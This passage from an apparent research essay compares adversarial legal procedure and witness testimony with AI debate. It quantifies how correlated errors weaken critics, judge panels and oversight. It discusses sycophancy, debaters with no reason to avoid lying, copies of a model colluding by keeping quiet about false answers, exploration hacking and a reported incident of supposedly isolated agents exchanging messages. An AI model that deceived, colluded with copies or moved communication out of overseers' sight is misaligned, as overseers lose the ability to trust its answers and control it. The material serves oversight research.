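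$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.2} \approx 0.78$$

so the arbitrator should rule for the buyer. But this works only if the arbitrator knows roughly how often each side would have had proof. A judge who is much weaker than two AI debaters may have no idea what they could have found.

Other models give less support to adversarial procedure. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compares a procedure in which each party shows the judge only its most favourable evidence with one in which the judge investigates and takes the average of a neutral sample. Neither procedure is always better, since the parties know more but the investigating judge is impartial.

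The accuracy of an adversarial trial depends heavily on whether the two sides have similar resources. Suppose experts' estimates of a loss are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, and the true figure is £50,000. Each side collects ten estimates. The claimant submits its highest, the defendant submits its lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint, which averages £50,000. If the claimant can afford 20 estimates and the defendant only two, the figures they submit average about £95,000 and £33,000, and the midpoint rises to about £64,000. The judge could correct for this only by knowing how many estimates each side had discarded. Demougin and Deffains's *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* finds that the adversarial procedure delivers a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but that each side's wealth limits what it can investigate. It also finds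 that the inquisitorial procedure can be better because the state controls the spending.

The models also depend on how much a party loses by lying. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), the parties can distort evidence, but doing so reduces their payoff. A party testifies only when the evidence is strongly in its favour, and both stay silent when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. Neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial procedure is better in all conditions. If the parties lost nothing by distorting evidence, testimony would presumably be worth much less.

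### What the experiments on procedure found

Very few researchers have tested these ideas on people. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) could name only four earlier experiments that compared the two systems. The oldest, from 1972, is by the psychologist John Thibaut, the lawyer Laurens Walker and their colleagues. They biased some participants by first showing them similar cases that suggested guilt. Participants then heard the evidence in a new case from either one neutral presenter or two opposing ones. The bias affected the verdict less when two opponents presented the evidence. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that AI debate improved the accuracy of judges who held strong prior beliefs about COVID-19.

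In a companion experiment, the same group let law students buy facts about a case. Students who represented a client kept buying when the facts were going against that client, so the judge saw a more even balance of evidence than existed. Two equally energetic advocates can make a question look open even when nine tenths of the evidence points one way. A judge who sees equal word counts in an AI debate could also think the evidence is more balanced than it is.

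Thibaut and Walker became the best-known defenders of adversarial procedure, largely because the people in their experiments thought it fair. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, reports that experimental subjects always prefer it, whichever system their own country uses. But a procedure that seems fair isn't necessarily accurate. In their later theory, Thibaut and Walker recommended leaving control with the parties when the aim is a just division between competing interests, but giving it to a neutral third party when the aim is to find the truth, which is mostly what overseers of AI systems want.

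In a more direct test, published by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues in 2000, one party to a laboratory dispute had a damaging fact to hide. An inquisitorial judge brought the fact out more often than the adversarial procedure when the other party knew nothing about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some related information. The opponent's knowledge also mattered in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where a critic helped only if it could recognise wrong answers better than the judge could alone.

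### How an AI system differs from a witness

In a trial, witnesses report facts and lawyers argue about them. A lawyer who wants to assert a fact has to prove it through a witness or a document. AI debaters arguing about a hidden text act like lawyers with exhibits. When there is no text, as in the debates about supersonic aircraft, each debater is both the lawyer and the only witness for its side.

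| | Human witness in court | AI system under examination |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Usually saw or heard the event | Mostly training data, or a document it has just read |
| Penalty for lying | Prosecution, loss of reputation | Lower reward in training, if the judge notices |
| Memory | Fades, and changes with each retelling | Weights stay fixed between training runs, but the system can still invent details |
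| Suggestibility | Lasting, and hard to separate from memory | Can be strong, but a reset removes it |
| Advocates | Often unequal in money and skill | Can be copies with equal resources |
| Rules of evidence | Detailed, enforced by a judge | Whatever the designer builds in |
| Appeal | Slow, and mostly about legal errors | Other judges can read the same transcript at once |
| Repetition | Each interview affects the next | Can answer the same question thousands of times from the same starting point |
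| Records | Statements, sometimes a recording | Full logs of inputs, outputs and tool use, if the operator keeps them |

Resetting a model lets an overseer check whether a leading question is producing its answers, which courts can't do with a human witness. Psychologists know whether a cross-examined child was right only because they staged the event. In a real case, nobody can question the same child again as if the first interview had never happened. An overseer can ask 100 fresh copies of a model "The part failed in March, didn't it?" and another 100 "The part failed in May, didn't it?" If 95 in the first group say March and 90 in the second say May, the question is producing the answer. If nearly all the copies in both groups say March, they are not just following the question, although March may still be wrong.

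This test matters because language models, too, tend to give in to a user who disagrees, which researchers call *sycophancy*. When a model withdraws a claim under hostile questioning, the judge shouldn't assume that it has corrected a mistake. By the same break-even formula, the more accurate a model is to begin with, the more likely pressing it is to do net harm, unless the pressure changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. Asking a fresh copy of the model a plain question takes almost no effort and serves the same purpose as the neutral interview a week later.

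Copies of a model are also easier to keep apart than people, because the operator can separate them before they have read anything. As with witnesses under Rule 615, separation works only if it covers every channel of communication. But an operator can check the logs for leaks, while a court can rarely check what witnesses have said to each other.

Federal Rule of Evidence 106 would also carry over directly to AI debate. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can have any other part introduced that in fairness ought to be considered with it. In the lease example from the start, B could use such a rule to make the judge read clause 14 with its opening words, "subject to clause 22". Software that checks quotations against the source could show the surrounding sentences automatically, but the judge would still need an opponent to find an amendment 150 pages later.

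Penalties for lying are harder to copy. A witness who risks prison has a reason to tell the truth even when a lie would probably succeed. Under the original rules of AI debate, a debater caught lying loses the debate, but a debater with a wrong answer would have lost without the lie, so it has nothing to lose by lying. A developer could set a larger penalty for refuted lies in training, but this would require a reliable way to tell lies from mistakes, and a judge who wrongly decided that a debater had lied would then do more harm.

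Evenly matched advocates are easier to arrange in AI debate than in court, because both can be copies of the same model with the same computing budget. The order and length of the speeches can still favour one side, as they did in DeepMind's runs without a word limit. Many courts face a similar problem and respond by letting one side speak first and last or by giving it the burden of proof. Designers of AI debates can vary these rules and measure the effect, which courts cannot do with real cases.

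Research on human lie detection applies least to AI systems. An AI system has no face or voice that reveals nerves, and its fluent, confident tone is weak evidence of whether it is right. We also lack good evidence on how an intelligent adult liar responds to careful questioning, because most of the experiments used honest adults or coached children. The human experiments neither support nor refute Wigmore's claim for an AI system that deceives on purpose.

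Human witnesses also have separate histories, which copies of a model lack. If a cyclist and a shopkeeper see the same collision, one may misjudge the speed and the other may miss the traffic light, but they stood in different places and tend to notice different things. When they agree on a detail that neither heard from the other, their agreement is fairly unlikely to have a common cause other than the event itself. Copies of a model, however, may agree because they share a learned error.

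## How much a second account adds when the two are correlated

Suppose the cyclist and the shopkeeper who saw the collision are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both say the traffic light was red. The shopkeeper's account adds less to the cyclist's the more likely the two are to make the same mistake.

### Agreement between two witnesses

Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

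$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The cyclist says "red" with probability 0.8 if the light was red and 0.2 if it was green, so this testimony alone favours red by 4 to 1. If the shopkeeper's mistakes are independent of the cyclist's, both say "red" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the light was red and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it was green, so their agreement favours red by 16 to 1.

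Now suppose the shopkeeper repeats the cyclist's answer half the time and otherwise relies on memory. If the light was red, the probability that both say "red" is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72. If it was green, the probability that both say "red" is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. The ratio is only 6 to 1. If the shopkeeper always repeated the cyclist, the ratio would be 4 to 1, the same as for the cyclist alone.

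| Shopkeeper repeats the cyclist | Both say "red" if it was red | Both say "red" if it was green | Ratio | Chance of red, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 64% |
| Half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 40% |
| Always | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 31% |

The difference matters most for claims that were already unlikely. If red had only a 10% chance at the start, two independent witnesses who say red make it more likely than not, but two witnesses aren't enough if half the time the second just copies the first.

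Copying also makes mistakes harder to notice. When the cyclist is wrong, an independent shopkeeper disagrees 80% of the time, but one who copies half the time disagrees only 40% of the time. Disagreement between equally reliable witnesses gives an investigator a reason to look further, even though it doesn't show who is right.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because independent mistakes are seldom the same. With four equally likely answers and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the odds that an agreed answer is right are 48 to 1. But mistakes tend to cluster on the most tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the odds fall to about 18 to 1, even if two models fail on the same question no more often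 than chance would predict.

### The effective number of witnesses

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence by the correlation *r* between two witnesses' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the witnesses always err together. For the shopkeeper who copies half the time, *r* is 0.5. If both witnesses copied a third person half the time, *r* would be only 0.25, because a shared mistake would usually require both to copy at once. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) proves that in this case the correlation is the square of the copying rate if everyone is equally accurate.

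With *n* accounts, the effective number of witnesses is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

The average of *n* independent estimates has 1/*n* of the variance of a single estimate. If every pair has correlation *r*, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the *n* estimates are only as precise as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. When *r* = 0.6, five accounts are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent accounts. A hundred are equivalent to 1.66, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 1.67. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to a panel of nine language models and finds that they are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

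The result agrees fairly well with Bayes' rule. The cyclist and the half-copying shopkeeper are worth 2/1.5 = 1.33 independent witnesses. Each independent witness multiplies the odds by 4, so the two together would multiply them by 4^1.33, or about 6.3. The exact figure from Bayes' rule is 6.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that estimate a quantity and found that the upper limits on the combined value of dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low".

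The formula assumes that every pair of accounts has the same correlation. Suppose two of three accounts are identical and the third is independent. The average correlation is 1/3, so the formula gives the equivalent of 1.8 independent witnesses. That is correct for someone who weights all three accounts equally, but noticing the duplicate and counting it only once raises the number to 2.

The effective number also doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. This is because correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more voters are wrong together, a point Kaniovski (2008) makes in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. For example, three voters who are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25 between every pair, have an effective number of 2. The majority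 is wrong 8% of the time if all three are wrong whenever two are, but 24% of the time if the three are never all wrong at once.

### Juries that share their mistakes

The idea that many weak judges can together make a strong one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time on a question with two answers, and the voters' errors are independent, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right increases with the group's size and approaches 1.

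The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be dependent even when voters never influence each other, because a common cause, such as the same misleading evidence or the same way of thinking, can lead them to err together. Copies of a model have the same weights, which are a common cause of every answer they give.

Later theorems allow some dependence. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between voters is low enough, and larger juries need a lower correlation. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato 2016) extends the result for large groups to many other voting rules, provided the average correlation becomes small as the group grows. Copies of one model don't meet this condition, because the average correlation between them stays the same as more are added.

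Suppose, as in the "opinion leader" model, that each of a great many voters copies the same leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently, and that the leader and the independent votes are each right 80% of the time. When the leader is wrong, about 0.8(1 − π) of the voters still get the answer right. That share is above one half when π is below 0.375, so a large enough group outvotes the leader's mistakes. Above 0.375, which is also the limit in Karge's more general theorem, the majority follows the leader and is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

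The effective number of witnesses does not show this. With π = 0.5, the correlation is 0.25, so a very large group counts as four independent voters. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the accuracy of a vote by treating the group as that many independent voters and using a bell curve. That method would give 93% here, which is 13 points too high.

According to Pivato, Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed in 2004 that even a very large population can't be more reliable than the few sources all its members rely on. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarize their jury theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The same seems true of panels of AI judges, but only if the shared influences help the judges more often than they mislead them.

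### Asking the same model many times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Asking it many times and taking the most common answer tends to remove random mistakes, but not those the model makes consistently.

Suppose 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions are ordinary, and a model answers each of these correctly in 85% of its attempts. The other 10% are traps, which it answers correctly in only 35% of its attempts. A single attempt at a random question is right 80% of the time. The majority of three attempts is right 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 is right 91% of the time. More attempts than that slightly reduce accuracy, because the majority becomes even more likely to be wrong on trap questions. With a very large number of attempts, the majority is right on every ordinary question and wrong on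 every trap question, for an accuracy of 90%.

The gain from voting among a model's attempts depends on how much of its error is random. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used voting to raise a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this gain to different attempts going wrong in different places.

Repeated runs add less on other tasks. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not improve results for the worst-represented group. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tested models on legal documents, taking a vote over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage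 points.

Changing the prompt can help a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) gave one model three different sets of context for classifying speakers at council meetings. Accuracy was 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%, and a majority vote raised it to 87.7%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

Counting how many sources agree cannot distinguish an error they share from the truth. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) makes this point about scientific data collected from many papers. A typing error in one paper stands out against the others, but if most of the papers contain the same misreading of a unit, the correct values look like the mistakes. Finding the error then requires checking the values against the laws of physics or tracing where they came from.

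### Does coherent testimony point to the truth?

Philosophers have argued about whether accounts are more likely to be true because they fit together. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support each other without any foundation outside the set. To make this plausible, C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour used the example of unreliable witnesses who independently agree on the details of a crime. According to *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, the witnesses' agreement is supposed to count as evidence even if we wouldn't have believed any of them alone.

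Erik Olsson argued against this in his book *Against Coherence* (2005). The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on the book explains that agreement helps only if each witness has some credibility to begin with. If the cyclist and the shopkeeper both answer by tossing a coin, they both say "red" with a probability of 0.25 whatever the colour of the light, so their agreement is no evidence of its colour. If each is right only 30% of the time, their agreement on red is evidence for green, because they both say "red" with a probability of 0.49 when the light is green and 0.09 when it is red.

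Even with credible and independent witnesses, a more coherent story isn't always more probable. Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, conclude that no ranking of stories by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent one deserves more belief, all else being equal. Suppose three independent witnesses each report one fact, and all three facts have a 10% chance of being true together. In story A, there is a 30% chance that exactly one fact is false and a 60% chance that all three are false. In story B, there is a 10% chance that exactly one is false and an 80% chance that exactly two are. If the witnesses are 80% reliable, their reports make B more likely than A to be entirely true (57% against 54%). If they are 60% reliable, A is more likely (21% against 19%). A ranking by coherence alone would have to put the same story first in both cases, so it would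 favor the less probable story in one of them.

*On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007) suggests several ways for coherentists to escape these results. Both sides of the dispute assume independent witnesses, though. That assumption matters more than the dispute to someone overseeing copies of a model, because the copies aren't independent.

### Why shared errors affect debate differently

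In a debate, an objection can be useful even if it comes from a copy of the system that gave the answer. The judge doesn't have to rely on the debaters' agreement, and if the judge can check the objection, it doesn't matter whether the critic's errors are independent of the proposer's.

Shared weights may even help against deliberate lies. If a proposer can recognize that its answer is false, a critic with the same weights probably can too, and the critic gains by pointing it out as long as the two don't collude. The danger is an error that neither can recognize, because then the critic won't object.

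Suppose the proposer is wrong on 20% of questions. The critic catches 70% of the errors, never objects to a right answer, and always convinces the judge. Wrong answers then slip through on 6% of questions. Now suppose the critic is blind to half of the proposer's errors and catches 70% of the rest. The share that slips through is

$$0.2 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3) = 0.13$$

or 13% of questions, more than twice as many.

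The critic's silence is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. When the critic catches 70% of all errors and never challenges a right answer, right answers are about 3.3 times as likely as wrong ones to go unchallenged, and 93% of unchallenged answers are right. With the shared blind spot, the critic stays silent on 65% of errors, so the ratio falls to about 1.5, and 86% of unchallenged answers are right.

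A developer could easily miss this problem by testing the critic on planted mistakes. If these all happen to be of a kind the critic can recognise, the measured catch rate will be 70%, but the rate on the proposer's own mistakes is 35%. The test has to use mistakes that the proposer makes naturally, and someone has to find them without relying on another copy of the model.

Adding critics of the same kind helps only with errors that kind of critic can detect. If two copies miss detectable errors independently, wrong answers go uncaught on 10.9% of questions, and more copies can never bring this below 10% because they share the same blind spots. With two critics that had no blind spots and missed errors independently, the figure would be only 1.8%.

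The judge may miss the same errors as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the trained model in their experiment had similar architectures and training data. A human judge is less likely to share a model's particular mistakes, but still has to find an error without help if neither debater raises it.

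## Measured correlation between models and what it does to debates and panels

AI models can make the same mistakes because they have the same weights, learned from similar data, are working from the same material, or have the same aims. Most measurements compare models from different developers, so they mainly capture the effect of similar training data.

### Where shared errors come from

Suppose two AI systems must decide whether a tenant gave enough notice, and the answer depends on the year the law changed. If they are copies of a model that learned the wrong year, both will get it wrong. The simplest remedy is to replace one copy with a different model. Further training can also help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) counts a base model and its post-trained version as separate families because they often behave very differently.

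Two models from different companies may give the same wrong year for an event if both companies trained on the same web pages. An overseer can't change the training data but can test several models on questions with known answers and pick two that tend to get different questions wrong.

Unrelated models will also fail together if both receive a copy of the law with the date misprinted. Giving them separate sources helps, as does hiding each model's answer from the other until both have answered. Copies of the same model can also benefit from different contexts. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can find errors in its own work with no change to its weights. The checking copy can compare several attempts, focus on a single claim, or look up a source that none of the attempts used.

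If both systems are trying to make the tenant lose, each may give the wrong year on purpose. Separate sources wouldn't help with that, but rewarding one system for exposing the other might.

### Abler models make more similar mistakes

Two good models often agree simply because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. A useful measure of similarity has to subtract this chance agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do so with a measure they call CAPA:

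$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%. If the two models actually agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. κ is 0 when the models agree as often as independent models would, and negative when they agree less often.

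CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas older measures compared only whether both models were right or both were wrong. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that lean slightly towards opposite answers count as more alike than two that are certain of opposite answers. For yes-or-no questions, if two equally accurate models each give a single answer, κ equals the error correlation *r* in the formula for the effective number of witnesses.

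Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and switching to a different neural network architecture did not seem enough to avoid it. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. All these models are much weaker than current ones, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. If it has, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but a second model will be less likely to catch those that remain.

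### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

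These figures leave out how often two models fail on the same questions, so they are not error correlations. But at the Helm rate, two models that both fail on a question would give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, leaving no disagreement to warn an overseer.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than having the same developer, which added only 2 percentage points. They estimated that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points, while having the same developer added about 7 and having the same architecture added about 8.

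Some of the agreement among the best models may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as agreeing on a mistake. The fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its marked errors that come from a wrong key.

Models with different brand names may also be the same model. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection between them.

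### Forecasts of 568 events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

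Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data. Spiro therefore flagged the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. Excluding these questions changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. This check misses questions whose outcomes were in the training data of only one or two models.

A more serious problem is that both errors in a pair contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the events happen, and two programs each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast. When an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and when it doesn't, both are too high. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random forecast has a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

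$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = 0.75$$

Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore weak evidence that the models share a bias. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

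People may share some of these biases. Across five topics, the Metaculus crowd's pattern of errors correlated strongly with the models' pattern before ChatGPT's release (0.87), but not on later questions (−0.28). Five topics are too few to rely on, but models learn from human writing, so a human judge may be less independent of them than one would hope.

### Judges favour models like themselves

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models favour their own text when they evaluate it. Several leaderboards that use AI judges leave the judge out of the ranking and assume this solves the problem. Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers.

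Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble an accurate judge. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

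Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A weak judge in a debate has the same problem if it relies on its own answer instead of the arguments.

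If two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a judge's preference for their style helps both equally, but shared mistakes can help one side. In proposer-critic debate, a judge from the same model family may start with the same wrong answer as the proposer, and the critic then has to persuade the judge to change it.

Similarity also matters when a weaker model supervises a stronger one in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed more from its supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy). This suggests that a judge whose knowledge differs from that of the model being trained may be a better source of reward, although the supervisors in this study supplied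 labels and did not judge debates.

### Panels of AI judges

Correlated errors make a unanimous vote less reliable. In the nine-model panel that Kohli found to be equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, all nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. About half of the errors on those 51 items came from a shared tendency to find a contradiction where there was none.

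Hossain and colleagues estimate that their panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the judges' shared errors. Ignoring the correlation also makes results look more certain than they are. In samples of 100 comparisons between two responses, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant preference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison only once.

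Carro and colleagues tested whether panels of AI judges improve when the judges discuss a debate. Each panel had three or seven judges, some prompted to hold a true belief about the general topic and the others a false one. In some panels every judge was Claude Sonnet 4, while in others the researchers picked each judge at random from five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The judges read a debate, gave verdicts, discussed the debate over three rounds and then gave verdicts again.

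| Seven-judge panels | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models mixed | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 only | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |

The discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy by 6 points (p = 0.006), while the small drop in the single-model panels was not significant. About half of the mixed panels' gain made up for a drop during the debate, also not significant, so they gained only 3 points from start to finish.

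The judges tended to give in to the majority. In the seven-judge Claude panels, minority judges who had been told the truth gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion therefore favored the right answer only in the mixed panels. Forcing three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

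It is unclear how much of this comes from using different models. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personas, with details such as age, and these panels were more accurate from the start. Some of the other models may also have responded more to evidence. When judging alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up an assigned false belief more readily than Claude Sonnet 4. Testing a single-model panel for each of the five models, and a Claude panel with different personas, would help separate these explanations.

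Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three with any of the methods tested. But the experiment is a poor test of whether adding judges helps in general. The researchers always assigned the majority belief to just one more judge than the minority belief, 2 to 1 or 4 to 3, and the majority belief was false in half the panels. If every judge voted for the belief assigned in its prompt, accuracy would be 50% whatever the size of the panel.

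### Critics from another model family

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI reviewers look for 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the originals. Two fresh Opus sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Opus session and one GPT-5.4 session together found 56.7% (p = 0.006).

The reviewers from different families found more varied errors. Of the errors that at least one of two Opus sessions found, both sessions found 52%, compared with 37% to 46% for two different models. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 sessions, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Opus, so using a different family is no advantage if the reviewer is too weak.

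The evidence has other weaknesses. Song worked alone, the records of the Opus sessions contain no raw model output, and Song excluded one run of an Opus comparison condition because its origin was uncertain. More importantly, the experiment used planted errors, which may not resemble the mistakes Opus makes on its own, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-5.4 can detect errors that Opus misses.

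*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies natural mistakes, including ones that a model repeats every time it is asked. The researchers tried to detect wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B with the help of a second model. Llama models worked better in this role than Qwen models of similar size, and larger models worked better than smaller ones within each family. The method uses small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, so the results are only indirect evidence about critics that have to explain a fault to a judge.

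Elasky and colleagues had tested only pairs of models from the same family. A reader suggested that such models might understand each other's arguments better but might also miss the same errors. The team replied that they expected the shared blind spots to matter more and that they would test pairs from different families within days. Neither the preprint nor the updated post includes those results.

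A critic from another family can be useful even if it is weaker. In the earlier example, the proposer was wrong on 20% of questions, and a critic from its own family was blind to half of those errors and caught 70% of the rest, which left 13% of questions with an uncaught error. Suppose an outside critic has no blind spots in common with the proposer and catches half of all errors. That leaves 10%. If it catches only 30%, it leaves 14%, slightly worse than the critic with the blind spot. Using the 50% critic and the family critic together, with independent misses, leaves

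$$0.2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.065$$

or 6.5%. The best choice is therefore often to add an outside critic rather than to replace the one already there. The judge still has to tell good objections from bad ones, and two critics will raise more of both.

### Could copies cooperate?

A critic might miss an error because of a blind spot, but it could also see the error and keep quiet. If a proposer gives a false answer to serve some aim, a critic with the same weights may share that aim and leave the answer unchallenged. Copies that reason alike could coordinate in this way without exchanging messages.

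A critic might keep quiet about a false answer from a similar model. The usual reply is that debate gives the proposer and the critic opposite rewards. Suppose the proposer gives a false answer. If the critic keeps quiet, the proposer's reward is 0.8 and the critic's is 0.2. If the critic exposes the answer, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.7. The critic's reward is 0.5 higher when it exposes the answer, so training makes that more likely. This holds even when one model plays both roles, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because training compares the critic's attempts with each other.

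The reply fails if the judge ignores the objection, or if exploration hacking keeps the critic from ever raising it during training. Opposite rewards also don't give the model as a whole a reason to prefer honesty. The game is constant-sum, so a model that cared about the total reward for both roles would get the same amount whatever it did. A model that cared about something outside the game might accept a lower reward as critic to get it. After training, the rewards stop, and only habits learned in training can keep the copies opposed.

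Brown, Kirch and colleagues told two debaters with the same weights to cooperate on certain topics. The debaters agreed less often on those topics than on others, so the researchers ruled out collusion as the reason for slower learning on those topics. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages during an incident in July. Using models from different developers would not by itself prevent such exchanges.
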